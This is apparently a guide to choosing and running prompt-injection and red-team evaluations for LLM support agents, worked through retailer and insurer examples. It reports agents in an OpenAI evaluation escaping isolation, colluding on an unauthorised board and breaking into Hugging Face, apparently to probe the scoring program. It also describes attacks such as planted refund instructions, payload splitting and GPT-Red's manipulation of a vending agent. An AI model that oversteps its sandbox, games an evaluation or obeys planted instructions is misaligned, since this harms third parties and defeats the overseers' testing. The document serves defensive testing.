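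Protections outside the model can make an application much safer than the model's score suggests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a filter on replies wouldn't stop an agent from issuing a refund before it replies.

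Permissions determine how much harm a successful attack can do. Suppose the support agent obeys 4% of planted instructions to issue a refund. If the payment software rejects refunds above $50 unless a manager approves them, each success costs the retailer at most $50. Without that limit, one success could cost thousands of dollars, although the attack success rate would be the same.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against a live application, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The agent could do this because it had permission to set prices, place orders and cancel them. A higher minimum price in the software would have reduced the loss even if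 the model had been just as easy to fool.

### Why harmless tasks belong in the test

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on an attack test, so a developer also has to show that its model still does useful work. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not refuse more legitimate requests. It bases this claim partly on refusal tests it designed itself, but the announcement gives no figures for those tests.

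Ma and colleagues found that most of the ten defences they tested either made agents considerably less useful or failed to protect them. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues studied raised more false alarms than the other defences, and making them stricter would have blocked even more harmless text.

Some harmless test cases should look like attacks. A customer might write "please ignore my last message, the parcel has arrived", which a crude detector could mistake for an attempt to override the agent's instructions. Testers should also check whether the agent finishes the customer's task when a ticket contains planted text. An agent that stops work whenever it detects an attack won't issue a false refund, but it lets anyone who can add text to a ticket prevent the customer from getting help.

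Suppose a new guardrail cuts the success rate of planted instructions from 12% to 1%, but also reduces the share of ordinary tickets the agent resolves from 90% to 60%. If the retailer receives 1,000 ordinary tickets a day, its staff will have to handle 300 more. The retailer might accept this for an agent that can issue large refunds, but probably not for one that only looks up delivery dates.

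## Choosing among the candidates

The retailer now has a ranked list of test statements and a longer list of tools that might test them. It can drop the tools that fail a basic condition, compare the rest, and try the best few on a copy of its own system. It can then pick the smallest set that covers the important risks. If no tool tests a risk, the retailer's team has to write the test.

### Conditions a tool must meet

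A tool stays on the list only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Does it test one of the company's test statements?
2. Can it reach the system as deployed?
3. May it lawfully receive the data?
4. Does somebody maintain it?

The first question can rule out well-known tools. HarmBench, for example, tests whether a model will help with harmful requests such as writing malware, and none of the retailer's test statements cover that. If the team feels uneasy about dropping a famous benchmark, it should check whether its list is missing a risk.

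The answer to the second question depends on the test statement. A scanner that connects only to the chat window can test for false promises, but it can't put text in a customer's ticket. AgentDojo can do neither, because its bank and office are simulations. The retailer could still use it to compare models before building an agent.

The third question is who receives the test conversations, which may include the vendor and the suppliers of the attacker and judge models. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes OWASP's advice that buyers should expect specific answers about how long a vendor keeps data, who can see it and whether outside model suppliers receive it. If the conversations contain personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a written contract with any supplier that processes the data on the company's behalf. The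 retailer can avoid much of this by filling its test system with invented customers. It should also check that its model supplier's terms allow simulated attacks.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist for applying the fourth question to benchmarks. It covers whether the developers checked within the last year that the code is usable, whether users can report problems, and whether the benchmark lists a contact person. Tests written in-house also need an owner, or nobody will notice when a change to the ticket system stops them from working.

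### What laws and contracts require

Model developers have the clearest legal duties to test. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, and a code of practice describes how they can comply. According to *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects the model's behaviour rather than a fault in the test, and external validity if it also holds under real conditions.

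Neither the Act nor the code requires a particular benchmark or scanner, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. The retailer buys its model from a supplier, so the supplier has the duty to test it. The retailer may still have duties under data protection law or its industry's rules.

An insurance or customer contract might require a particular test, so the retailer should read its own contracts before it drops a tool. Insurers such as Armilla AI and Relm Insurance already use evaluation data to price liability cover for companies that operate AI, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). The comment doesn't quote any policy terms, and The Box Commons has an interest in showing demand for test results because it promotes independent certification of agents. If a salesperson claims that the law requires a particular product, the buyer can ask which clause requires it.

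### Comparing the tools that remain

Tools that meet all four conditions may still differ a great deal in quality and cost:

| Criterion | What to ask for or measure |
|---|---|
| Evaluator accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity on a hand-labelled sample of the company's own responses |
| Adaptive attacks | Whether the attacker uses the target's replies, and whether it has ever beaten a comparable system |
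| Reproducibility | Saved attacks, responses and settings, and how much results vary between runs |
| Cost per run | Charges for the attacker, target and judge models, plus staff time |
| Staff skill | Whether someone on the team can change a test without the vendor's help |
| Clarity of findings | Whether a developer can repeat the attack from the report and find the cause |
| Independence | Whether the seller also sells the model or guardrail in the test |

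The cost per run can be hard to work out from a price list. Suppose the retailer tests its public chatbot with 300 conversations of up to 20 messages. Each message may need one call to the attacker model, one to the chatbot and one to the judge, which makes up to 18,000 calls. At one cent per call, the run costs $180. If two people then each label the same 200 responses, at a minute and a half per response, that takes ten hours of staff time, which probably costs more than the calls.

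A single run can't show how much results vary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study in which researchers ran 14 models five times on each task, and the same agent often produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Two agents with the same average score can also fail in different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, developers can investigate those tasks, but if its failures change from run to run, they have no obvious place to start.

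The seller's interests also affect what a report includes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), points out that model developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers disclose different things because their interests differ. The retailer can handle this the same way as OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo, by repeating the most important tests with another supplier's tool.

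#### Why a total score can mislead

Companies often choose between products by adding up points, which can favor a tool that can't run the test they need. Suppose the retailer gives each tool 0 to 5 points on each of the four conditions and seven criteria, for a maximum of 55. A polished platform that can't put text in a ticket gets 0 for reaching the system and 5 for everything else, or 50 in total. A plainer tool that can put text in a ticket gets 4 for everything, or 44. The platform wins, although the retailer's test requires putting text in a ticket.

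Weights don't reliably solve this. The plainer tool would score highest only if the condition counted for more than 2.5 times as much as each of the others, and the team would have no reason to choose such a large weight in advance. It is simpler to treat the conditions as pass or fail and score only the tools that pass.

Published ratings can have the same problem. Reuel and colleagues give a benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each criterion, and consider an average of 10 or more reasonably good. Maintenance has only three criteria, so a benchmark that got 0 for checking its code and 15 for each of the other two would average exactly 10. It would count as reasonably well maintained even though its code might no longer run. Anyone using such a rating should look at the score for each criterion.

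### Published selection criteria

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, from February 2026, is the published guide closest to a buyer's problem. It covers both consulting firms and automated tools, and treats simple systems such as chatbots separately from agents. According to Help Net Security, the warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and agent tests limited to the agent's text. Good signs include multi-turn tests that the buyer can repeat, new findings specific to the customer's system, and human verification of serious findings. OWASP also warns against severity scores if the vendor doesn't explain how it calculated them.

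usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), a review by a German company that sells penetration tests, calls the guide solid but finds three faults. The division into simple and advanced systems is too broad, automated tools get too much attention, and the guide neglects the websites and other software around the model. The first criticism is easy to check against the retailer's support agent, which looks like a simple chatbot but can issue refunds. The second may be right too, though usd earns money from the expert testing it recommends.

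OWASP's Red Teaming Manual, published on 20 October 2026, divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. A buyer could check a testing firm's proposal against these phases. For example, a proposal that ends with a list of successful attacks has left out remediation. The manual is meant to help people carry out tests, so a buyer comparing two scanners would get more help from the vendor criteria.

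NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks with verifiable answers and less suitable for subjective or changing tasks. A 20-message argument about a refund is closer to the second kind. NIST also recommends confidence intervals and warns that internet access during a test can let a model look up the answers. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, describes a statistical method for measuring uncertainty more precisely, using data from 22 models on three benchmarks that don't involve an attacker.

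Readers of the NIST draft found gaps that matter for security. Researchers at Princeton University object that it presents repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, when evaluators need them to learn whether an agent behaves consistently. They also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average can hide a rare disaster. The Box Commons points out that the draft doesn't say how often to repeat an evaluation or which changes should trigger a new one. NIST may address these comments in the final version.

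The international network gives more detailed advice on choosing existing benchmarks. Evaluators should read some of the test items, check that the difficulty suits the models they want to compare, and consider whether developers may have trained their models on the questions. The network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily. For the retailer, leaked phone numbers are easier to count than false promises, but they aren't necessarily a greater risk. The network's document doesn't cover red-teaming, agents, the design of new tests or the interpretation of results.

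Reuel and colleagues provide the most specific criteria for judging a benchmark's quality, listing 46. They applied them to 24 benchmarks and found that most didn't report the statistical significance of their results or make them easy to reproduce. The criteria cover AI benchmarks in general, so a security benchmark could meet every one and still contain only weak attacks.

These guides cover different subjects, but their advice overlaps. NIST, the international network and Reuel and colleagues all want evaluators to define what they are measuring, and OWASP asks vendors for realistic threat models. All of them value results that others can reproduce. But the international network and Reuel and colleagues assess each benchmark separately, so a company could follow their advice and still choose three good tests that all measure the same risk.

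### How missing vendors limit a comparison

Buyers who would rather rely on an independent comparison may find that half the market is missing. For *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, the study mentioned earlier that tested only 7 of 13 products, Sayon Palit and Daniel Woods searched for guardrails in August 2024. Only four of the nine proprietary vendors offered a free trial, and the results cover three proprietary products and all four open-source ones. (The paper's section on limitations says that the researchers tested four proprietary tools, which doesn't match the results or the total of seven.)

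Palit and Woods name Lakera Guard and LLM Guard as the best overall, but they compared only seven products. Vendors who offer trials may be more confident in their products, or may find trials a good way to sell software. The researchers suggest that an organisation with more influence over vendors, such as MITRE, could arrange a fuller comparison.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to rank the seven guardrails. About 76% of the 500 test prompts were malicious, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have been about 76% accurate, even though it would have made the system useless. All seven guardrails scored lower than that. The best result was 74.6%, for Lakera Guard when each prompt came with the application's instructions.

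Real customers mostly send harmless messages, so a guardrail's alarms can be wrong more often in use than in the test. Without the application's instructions, Lakera Guard caught 50% of the test's malicious prompts and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, and about 96% of its alarms were correct. If the retailer received 1,000 messages and ten were malicious, the guardrail would, at the same rates, catch five of them and flag about 56 harmless messages, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct.

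The choice of attacks mattered too. With the application's instructions included, LLM Guard let through 5% of the attacks the researchers wrote by hand but 86% of those from promptmap, an open-source tool. The retailer couldn't tell from an average of the two which figure is closer to what its own attackers would achieve. The products may also have changed in the past two years, and LLM Guard no longer has a maintainer.

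Researchers depend on vendors' goodwill, but a customer can refuse to buy without a trial.

### A trial with planted weaknesses

A trial shows what a tool finds in a system whose weaknesses the company already knows. Suppose the retailer's team makes two copies of the support agent and fills both with invented customer records. The team plants ten weaknesses in the first copy. For example, it removes the refund limit from the payment software, puts a fake password in the agent's hidden instructions, and lets the agent read attached files without a filter. The team repairs all ten weaknesses in the second copy.

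Someone on the team should first exploit each planted weakness by hand. If nobody can, it may not be a weakness, and a tool shouldn't lose marks for missing it. The team should include some real faults that it has fixed in the past, because invented ones tend to be the kind testers already think of.

The trial also needs benign controls, which are cases with nothing to find. The repaired copy is one control, since a tool that reports the same ten weaknesses there is giving false alarms. The other is a set of ordinary tickets with no attack in them, which show whether the evaluator mistakes normal service for a successful attack. The results might look like this:

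| | Free scanner | Commercial platform |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses found, out of 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Same weaknesses reported on the repaired copy | 1 | 6 |
| Successful attacks reported on 200 ordinary tickets | 2 | 24 |

The platform found two more weaknesses than the scanner, but a test with only ten weaknesses is too small to show that it is better at finding them. The 95% confidence interval for the share found is about 35% to 93% for the scanner and 56% to almost 100% for the platform. The difference in false alarms on ordinary tickets, 1% against 12%, is too large to be chance. The team should also check which weaknesses each tool missed. If the scanner missed all three that involve text in tickets, the retailer can use it for the chat window and find another tool for the tickets.

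Both tools should get the same number of attempts against the same version of the agent. The retailer's own staff should run them, because a vendor's expert may get results that the staff can't repeat after the sale. The vendor shouldn't know which weaknesses the team planted. If several vendors are tested one after another, the team needs to save a few weaknesses for the later vendors, in case they have heard about the others.

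### Keeping the test away from real systems

An agent under test can do real damage if its tools are connected to real services. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the most serious case of 2026. On 11–13 July, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber-attack evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

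METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

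OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computers, so an escape was more dangerous than it would be for the retailer's support agent. But the retailer's tests also encourage an agent to misbehave. If the coding agent sends a real password to an outside address during a test, the test has caused the harm it was meant to measure. A red-teaming agent that chooses its own attacks may also reach systems that the retailer doesn't own.

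The test copy should match the real agent, but with substitutes for the services behind its tools, such as a payment service that moves no money and a mail server that stores messages without delivering them. The test machine should hold no real passwords, and its network should block every outside address except the model supplier's. The network should also record what it blocks, because an attack on the agent has succeeded if the agent tries to send a fake password, even if the attempt is blocked.

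The team should check the isolation before starting the run. A simple program on the test machine can try to reach an outside website, the real payment service and the files that contain the evaluator's rules. All three attempts should fail and set off an alarm. Someone should be assigned to respond to alarms and be able to stop the run. The account that pays for the model should have a spending limit.

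Isolation also protects the result. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the Hugging Face incident strengthened calls for test environments that resemble real conditions but give models fewer chances to manipulate or memorise the test. These aims can conflict because an agent may behave differently if it can tell the payment service is fake, so the substitutes should use realistic names, records and error messages.

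### Writing a test where none exists

Several of the retailer's test statements have no published benchmark. The team can write its own tests for these, using planted records, checks of the system's state, and cases it holds back until the end.

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether a product review can make its public chatbot insult customers. The tester submits the attack text through the review form on the test copy of the shop and asks the chatbot about the product. Before judging the reply, the tester confirms that the system retrieved the review. The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends planting text in documents that wouldn't rank first in a search, because these sometimes reach the model too.

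For an agent, the team records the state of the system before and after each attempt. To test for improper refunds, it invents a customer whose order is too old for a refund, plants an instruction in a ticket and compares the payment records. The comparison should cover more than refunds, because an agent that refuses to send money might still issue a voucher or change the date of the order.

The retailer also needs to run the same tickets without the planted text. Researchers at Princeton University found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in a customer service benchmark and occurred with every model, so an agent may give away money even without an attacker. If improper refunds follow 5% of the tickets with planted text and 3% of the clean ones, the attack accounts for only about two percentage points. A guardrail against prompt injection would then fix only part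 of the retailer's problem.

#### Keeping some cases back

If a team keeps fixing an agent until it passes 60 test cases, the agent may resist the attacks in those cases and few others. The team can instead use 40 of the cases while fixing the agent and hold back the other 20 until it seems ready. If attacks succeed far more often in those 20, the fixes were too specific to the 40.

The split should keep all versions of one attack idea in the same group. If a fake message from a manager appears in both groups with slightly different wording, the held-back cases will be too easy. Once the team has seen the results, the held-back cases can join the regression tests, but the next release needs new ones. NIST uses the same principle on a larger scale in its new evaluation programme, which tests models on data that developers haven't seen, as PYMNTS reports. The programme will begin with models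 that process images as well as text.

#### Measuring cost and time

To test for resource exhaustion, the team first measures the tokens, tool calls, money and seconds that ordinary requests use. Suppose a normal ticket costs 2 cents and takes four seconds. The test statement could then be: *A customer, using a single message, causes the support agent to spend more than 50 cents or more than 60 seconds. The tester observes this in the billing and server logs.*

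If each message costs the retailer 50 cents, an attacker who sends one every ten seconds can send 8,640 in a day and cost the retailer $4,320. Limiting each account to 100 messages a day reduces the loss to $50 per account. The test should therefore include the account limits, and the team should check how easily an attacker could open more accounts.

The report should give the cost of the most expensive requests as well as the average, because an attacker will repeat whichever message costs the most. The team should also send ordinary requests during the attack and time the replies, since the service can become too slow for customers while the bill stays low. If a hosted model's supplier forbids heavy load tests, the team can measure the cost of single requests on the real model and load-test the rest of the system with a substitute that returns prepared text.

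### Covering the risks with the fewest tools

The final choice is a covering problem: which few tools, taken together, test the most important statements? The team gives each statement a weight, such as 3 for a high risk, 2 for medium and 1 for low. A tool covers a statement only if the trial showed that it can detect the forbidden outcome. The value of adding a tool is:

gain = sum of the weights of the statements that it covers and no chosen tool covers yet

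The team picks the tool with the highest gain, recalculates the gains of the others, and repeats until the next tool would add little. Suppose the retailer has six statements with a total weight of 15:

- Text in a ticket causes an improper refund (3).
- Typed instructions cause an improper refund (3).
- A bug report makes the coding agent send out a password (3).
- An employee retrieves a personnel file without permission (3).
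- A visitor gets a false promise from the chatbot (2).
- A customer runs up a large bill (1).

| Tool | What it covers | Gain at the start | Gain after the platform | Gain after the platform and planted-text tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial platform | Both kinds of refund attack, false promises | 8 | – | – |
| The team's own planted-text tests | Tickets, bug reports | 6 | 3 | – |
| Free scanner | Typed refund attacks, false promises | 5 | 0 | 0 |
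| Access-control script | Personnel files | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Load test | Large bills | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The team picks the platform first, for a gain of 8 points. The planted-text tests and the access-control script would then add 3 points each, so the team takes both, in either order. Together, the three tools cover 14 of the 15 points. The scanner looked useful at the start but would now add nothing, and the load test would add only the remaining point.

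This method is quick, but it doesn't always find the best set. The planted-text tests, the scanner and the access-control script also cover 14 points with three tools, and the retailer wouldn't have to pay for the platform. The platform came first because it covers many statements, but the other tools together cover all of them too. After choosing a set, the team should therefore check whether it could replace any tool with a cheaper one. With five tools there are only ten possible sets of three, so the team can also compare them all.

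For longer lists, if a company can afford a fixed number of tools, picking the one with the highest gain each time is guaranteed to cover at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the weight that the best possible set of that size would cover. The result is often much closer to the best. The guarantee applies only to the weights that the team chose. If a risk could put the company out of business, the team should require a test for it, however small its gain.

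The retailer might still keep the scanner to check the platform's results on typed refund attacks, because that risk has the highest weight.

If the retailer decides against the load test, its report should list large bills as an untested risk. The OWASP AI Exchange treats such gaps as findings. A manager who sees the gap can accept the risk, pay for the test or limit how much each customer can add to the bill.

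## A worked example, from risk list to release decision

An insurer plans to release an assistant that answers customers' emails. It can read their policy files and issue refunds of up to $100 without staff approval. The insurer, its tools A and B, and all its numbers are invented, but the results from named sources are real.

### Five risks in order

The insurer's team agrees on five test statements:

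| Rank | Test statement | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A customer, using an email, causes the assistant to send out details from another customer's file. The tester puts invented details in every file and looks for them in outgoing emails.* | Files include medical records, and the insurer can't undo a leak |
| 2 | *An outsider, using text in an email or attachment, causes the assistant to issue a refund that the rules don't allow. The tester checks the payment records.* | Many people could try, but each refund is at most $100 |
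| 3 | *A customer, in up to ten emails, gets the assistant to confirm cover that the policy excludes. A claims handler compares the replies with the policy.* | It could cause a dispute, but staff review every claim before paying it |
| 4 | *A sender, using one email, causes the assistant to spend more than $1. The tester reads the billing log.* | The account with the model's supplier has a spending limit |
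| 5 | *A customer gets the assistant to write abuse or malware. The tester reads the reply.* | Only the person who asked for it sees it |

The refund attack is more likely than the leak, but the leak would do much more harm.

### The shortlist

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tests a problem that looks very close to the insurer's. In its 100 scripts, customers of ten kinds of service try to get refunds and other concessions they aren't entitled to. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. The most consistently effective technique was payload splitting, in which the attacker divides an instruction into harmless-looking parts and gets the agent to combine them. The insurer can use the paper's techniques in its own attack emails, but the published scores don't measure what its assistant would pay out. The benchmark judges only the agent's first reply, and the agent has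 no tools, so it can't move money.

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Reject | Covers only the lowest-ranked risk |
| InjecAgent | Reject | Uses prewritten tool results, so it can't test the insurer's refund process |
| Chat-testing platform | Reject | Can't send email, and the assistant has no chat window |
| Zhang's benchmark | Use for ideas | Tests one reply, without tools |
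| AgentDojo | Adapt | Checks what the agent did, and the insurer can replace the tools and tasks |
| Scanners A and B | Compare in a trial | Both can send emails and judge the replies |

The insurer can ask its model supplier for a HarmBench result, but even a perfect one wouldn't affect the release decision.

The chosen set consists of one of the two scanners, an adapted AgentDojo, two custom tests and a short human exercise. One custom test requests other customers' files directly from the file system, and the other measures the cost of long emails and large attachments.

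#### Adapting AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* describes an extensible environment rather than a static test suite. A version is available in Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests for the Inspect harness. Inspect Evals lists 40 ordinary tasks and 14 attack goals for the email and office suite, and 16 and 9 for the banking suite. The insurer keeps the software that checks the records but replaces the simulated tools with copies of its own mailbox, policy files and refund system. It writes 25 ordinary tasks, such as refunding a premium after a cancellation, and 300 different attack emails for each of the top two risks.

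This can take several days. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) spent that long fixing and extending AgentDojo. They added attack goals that it lacked, including stealing all of a user's cloud files, and the agent often carried them out.

The attack text needs work too. The Inspect version comes with one attack, a message that claims to override earlier instructions. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the email tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The target was a Claude model from October 2024, so these rates don't describe current models. The new attacks aren't public, so the insurer has to write its own.

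#### The human exercise

A claims handler, a developer who didn't work on the assistant, and an outside tester spend two days attacking the test copy. The red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) recommends that the person planning the attacks be independent of the system's managers, and that experts in the relevant field help with the scenarios. Here the claims handler is the field expert and knows which exclusions customers tend to dispute.

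The exercise finds a risk that nobody had listed. The assistant accepts a new bank account number by email, so an attacker can redirect a real customer's refund. The AgentDojo tests would have missed this because the refund itself is allowed. The insurer now makes customers log in to change their bank details, and adds a test for it.

### The trial of two scanners

The team sends 200 attack emails from each scanner to the test copy, and two people label all 400 replies. They find that 40 attacks succeeded, 22 of tool A's and 18 of tool B's. This difference is too small to show that either tool has stronger attacks. Each tool's evaluator then judges all 400 replies:

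| | Hand labels | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged as successful attacks | 40 | 60 | 38 |
| Correct flags | – | 32 | 34 |
| False alarms | – | 28 | 4 |
| Successful attacks missed | – | 8 | 6 |
| Attack success rate | 40/400 = 10% | 60/400 = 15% | 38/400 = 9.5% |
| Sensitivity | – | 32/40 = 80% | 34/40 = 85% |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | – | 32/60 = 53% | 34/38 = 89% |

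The insurer chooses tool B, mainly because of its higher precision. The difference in sensitivity comes from only two replies and could be chance, but the difference in false alarms is too large to be chance. If a developer needs 15 minutes to investigate each false alarm, tool A wastes seven hours per run and tool B wastes one.

Tool B's reported rate is also closer to the true 10%, but this is weaker evidence because its four false alarms nearly cancel out the six attacks it missed.

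A combined score could hide tool A's problem. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks evaluators by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Tool A gets 0.64 and tool B gets 0.87. Garak's scale rates scores above 0.6 and up to 0.8 as "good", so tool A would be rated "good" even though almost half of its alarms are false.

Precision will also fall as the assistant improves, because fewer of the flagged attacks will be real successes. If only 2% of attacks succeeded and the evaluators' error rates stayed the same, tool B's precision would drop to about 61% and tool A's to about 17%.

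The team reads the six replies that tool B missed. In four of them, the assistant confirmed cover that the policy excludes without using the word "covered". The team adds examples of this to the evaluator's instructions, then labels a new sample to check whether the change helped.

### The release decision

The insurer sets a separate limit for each risk before running the final tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a similar system for model updates, with measurable rules for each category of risk and a gate that blocks any update that breaks one. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every structured output correctly and have no security violations.

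An average across risks would be a poor basis for the decision. CAISI tested five attack goals and found an average success rate of 57%, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. The goal of stealing and deleting files had a low success rate, but it would do far more damage than the goal of sending a harmless email.

Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds in their trial by intuition. The insurer can calculate its refund limit from the financial loss it will accept. It expects up to 50 attack emails a month, each of which could cost it at most $100, and its finance manager will accept an average loss of $250 a month. The highest acceptable attack success rate is therefore 250 / (50 × 100), or 5%. Since the test gives only an estimate, the insurer requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below 5%.

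| Risk | Limit | First result | Limit met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Another customer's file | No disclosures from 300 attack emails | 9 disclosures | No |
| 2. Improper refund | Upper end of the interval below 5% | 4 refunds from 300 emails; upper end 3.4% | Yes |
| 3. False confirmation of cover | At most 2 in 100 exchanges | 5 | No |
| 4. Runaway cost | No email costs more than $1 | Highest cost 38 cents | Yes |
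| 5. Abuse or malware | No limit; record the result | 7 in 200 | – |
| Ordinary work | At least 75% of 200 emails handled correctly without staff | 84% | Yes |

The refund interval is probably too narrow because some of the 300 emails use similar ideas. The insurer accepts this because 3.4% is well below the limit.

The insurer has also decided in advance that a miss on either of the top two risks blocks the release. After a miss on the third or fourth, the head of claims can approve a release with restrictions. Nobody can change a limit after seeing the result.

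#### Fixing permissions first

The developers first rewrite the assistant's instructions, which reduces the number of disclosures from nine to two, still above the limit. They then trace the disclosures to the assistant's account, which can open every customer's file. They change the file system so that the account can open only the files of the customer whose email the assistant is answering.

The team sends 500 requests for other customers' files straight to the file system, which refuses them all. The team then repeats the 300 attack emails and finds no disclosures. ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), a European standard for AI security, supports this approach by requiring companies to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job.

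Unlike the new instructions, the permission change works even if a new attack or a model update makes the model follow every planted instruction. But it depends on the insurer knowing who sent the email, and senders can forge an address. Customers therefore have to log in before the assistant will discuss their file, and a conventional security tester checks the login.

The assistant met that limit for refunds, but its refund permissions still matter. If someone publishes a working attack, 5,000 people might try it instead of 50. At the measured rate of 1.3%, they would get about 67 refunds, worth up to $6,700. One person could also keep trying. When CAISI attempted each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The insurer therefore limits unapproved refunds to one per customer per year and $500 per day in total. Staff must approve any refund beyond those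 limits, which may delay some honest customers.

To reduce the third risk, the developers make the assistant pass questions about cover to staff. False confirmations fall to 1 in 100 exchanges. The share of ordinary emails that the assistant handles without staff falls from 84% to 78%, which is still above the minimum.

The general testing steps in the OWASP AI Exchange end with a retest after the fixes. The insurer repeats all its tests, not just the two that failed, because a fix for one risk can make another worse. The assistant then meets every limit, and the insurer releases it. The release record includes the result for abuse and malware, and a note that 300 attempts without a disclosure can't rule out a rate below about 1%.

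### When to test again

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, lists new model versions, edited prompts and updated documents among the changes that can alter a product's behaviour. The insurer writes down which changes require a new test:

| Change | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| New model version | All tests, with some new attacks, before customers use it |
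| Edited instructions | Saved attacks and ordinary emails |
| New tool or wider permissions | Updated threat model, new test statements, then all tests |
| New type of document, or a change to the search | File-access test and attacks hidden in documents |
| New or changed guardrail | Saved attacks, new attacks and ordinary emails |
| Newly reported attack | That attack and several variations |
| No known change | 20 saved emails every day, and a new human exercise every year |

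ETSI similarly advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and retest its security. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers model updates especially relevant to security if the application has tools or private data, and the insurer's assistant has both. The survey also warns that new documents in a search index can weaken a defence that worked at release.

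The daily emails are meant to catch changes the supplier doesn't announce. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day, while the next day's version failed one. They suspect a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary randomness could also explain the difference. They cite stronger evidence from Anthropic, which reported three faults affecting the same model in 2025, one of which sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place.

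*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a pinned model version where one is available. A pinned version has its own name, and the supplier keeps the model under that name fixed. This lets the insurer choose when to update, although the supplier may still change the software that runs the model.

#### Finding changes that the average hides

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a saved set of requests and a fresh one. It also gives a simple measure of how much the system's decisions have changed:

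D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces, such as a refund or a refusal, and gₜ₊₁(x) is the type that the next version produces. D is the probability that the two types differ, and a team can estimate it from its saved requests.

Suppose the old and new assistants each issue improper refunds for 6 of 200 saved emails, but only one of those emails is the same for both. The attack success rate is 3% for both versions. Ten emails have different outcomes, so D is 5%, and the team should investigate the five new failures. It should also run the old version twice, because some outcomes may change by chance. *RADE* points out that D can't detect a reply that becomes less accurate while the type of outcome stays the same.

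### Comparing results after a tool changes

A test result can also change because the tool changed. Inspect Evals reports that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 31.4% of the time in its version of AgentDojo, compared with 47.69% in the original, using the same model version and type of attack. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate rose slightly, from 7.31% to 8.5%. Inspect Evals lists several differences between the versions but doesn't identify which ones changed the scores. According to the US Department of Commerce, the US government's version of AgentDojo fixed faults, removed poor tasks and added new ones. A company that switched versions without recording it might wrongly think its model had become safer.

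The insurer therefore stores three sets of details with every result:

- **Target:** the model's exact name, the date and time, the assistant's instructions, its tools and permissions, and the version of the document index.
- **Attacks:** the tool's version, the text of every attack, and the settings, including the number of attempts.
- **Evaluator:** the rules, or the judge model's exact name and instructions.

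If the success rate then jumps from 1% to 6%, the team can check whether the assistant, the attacks or the evaluator changed.

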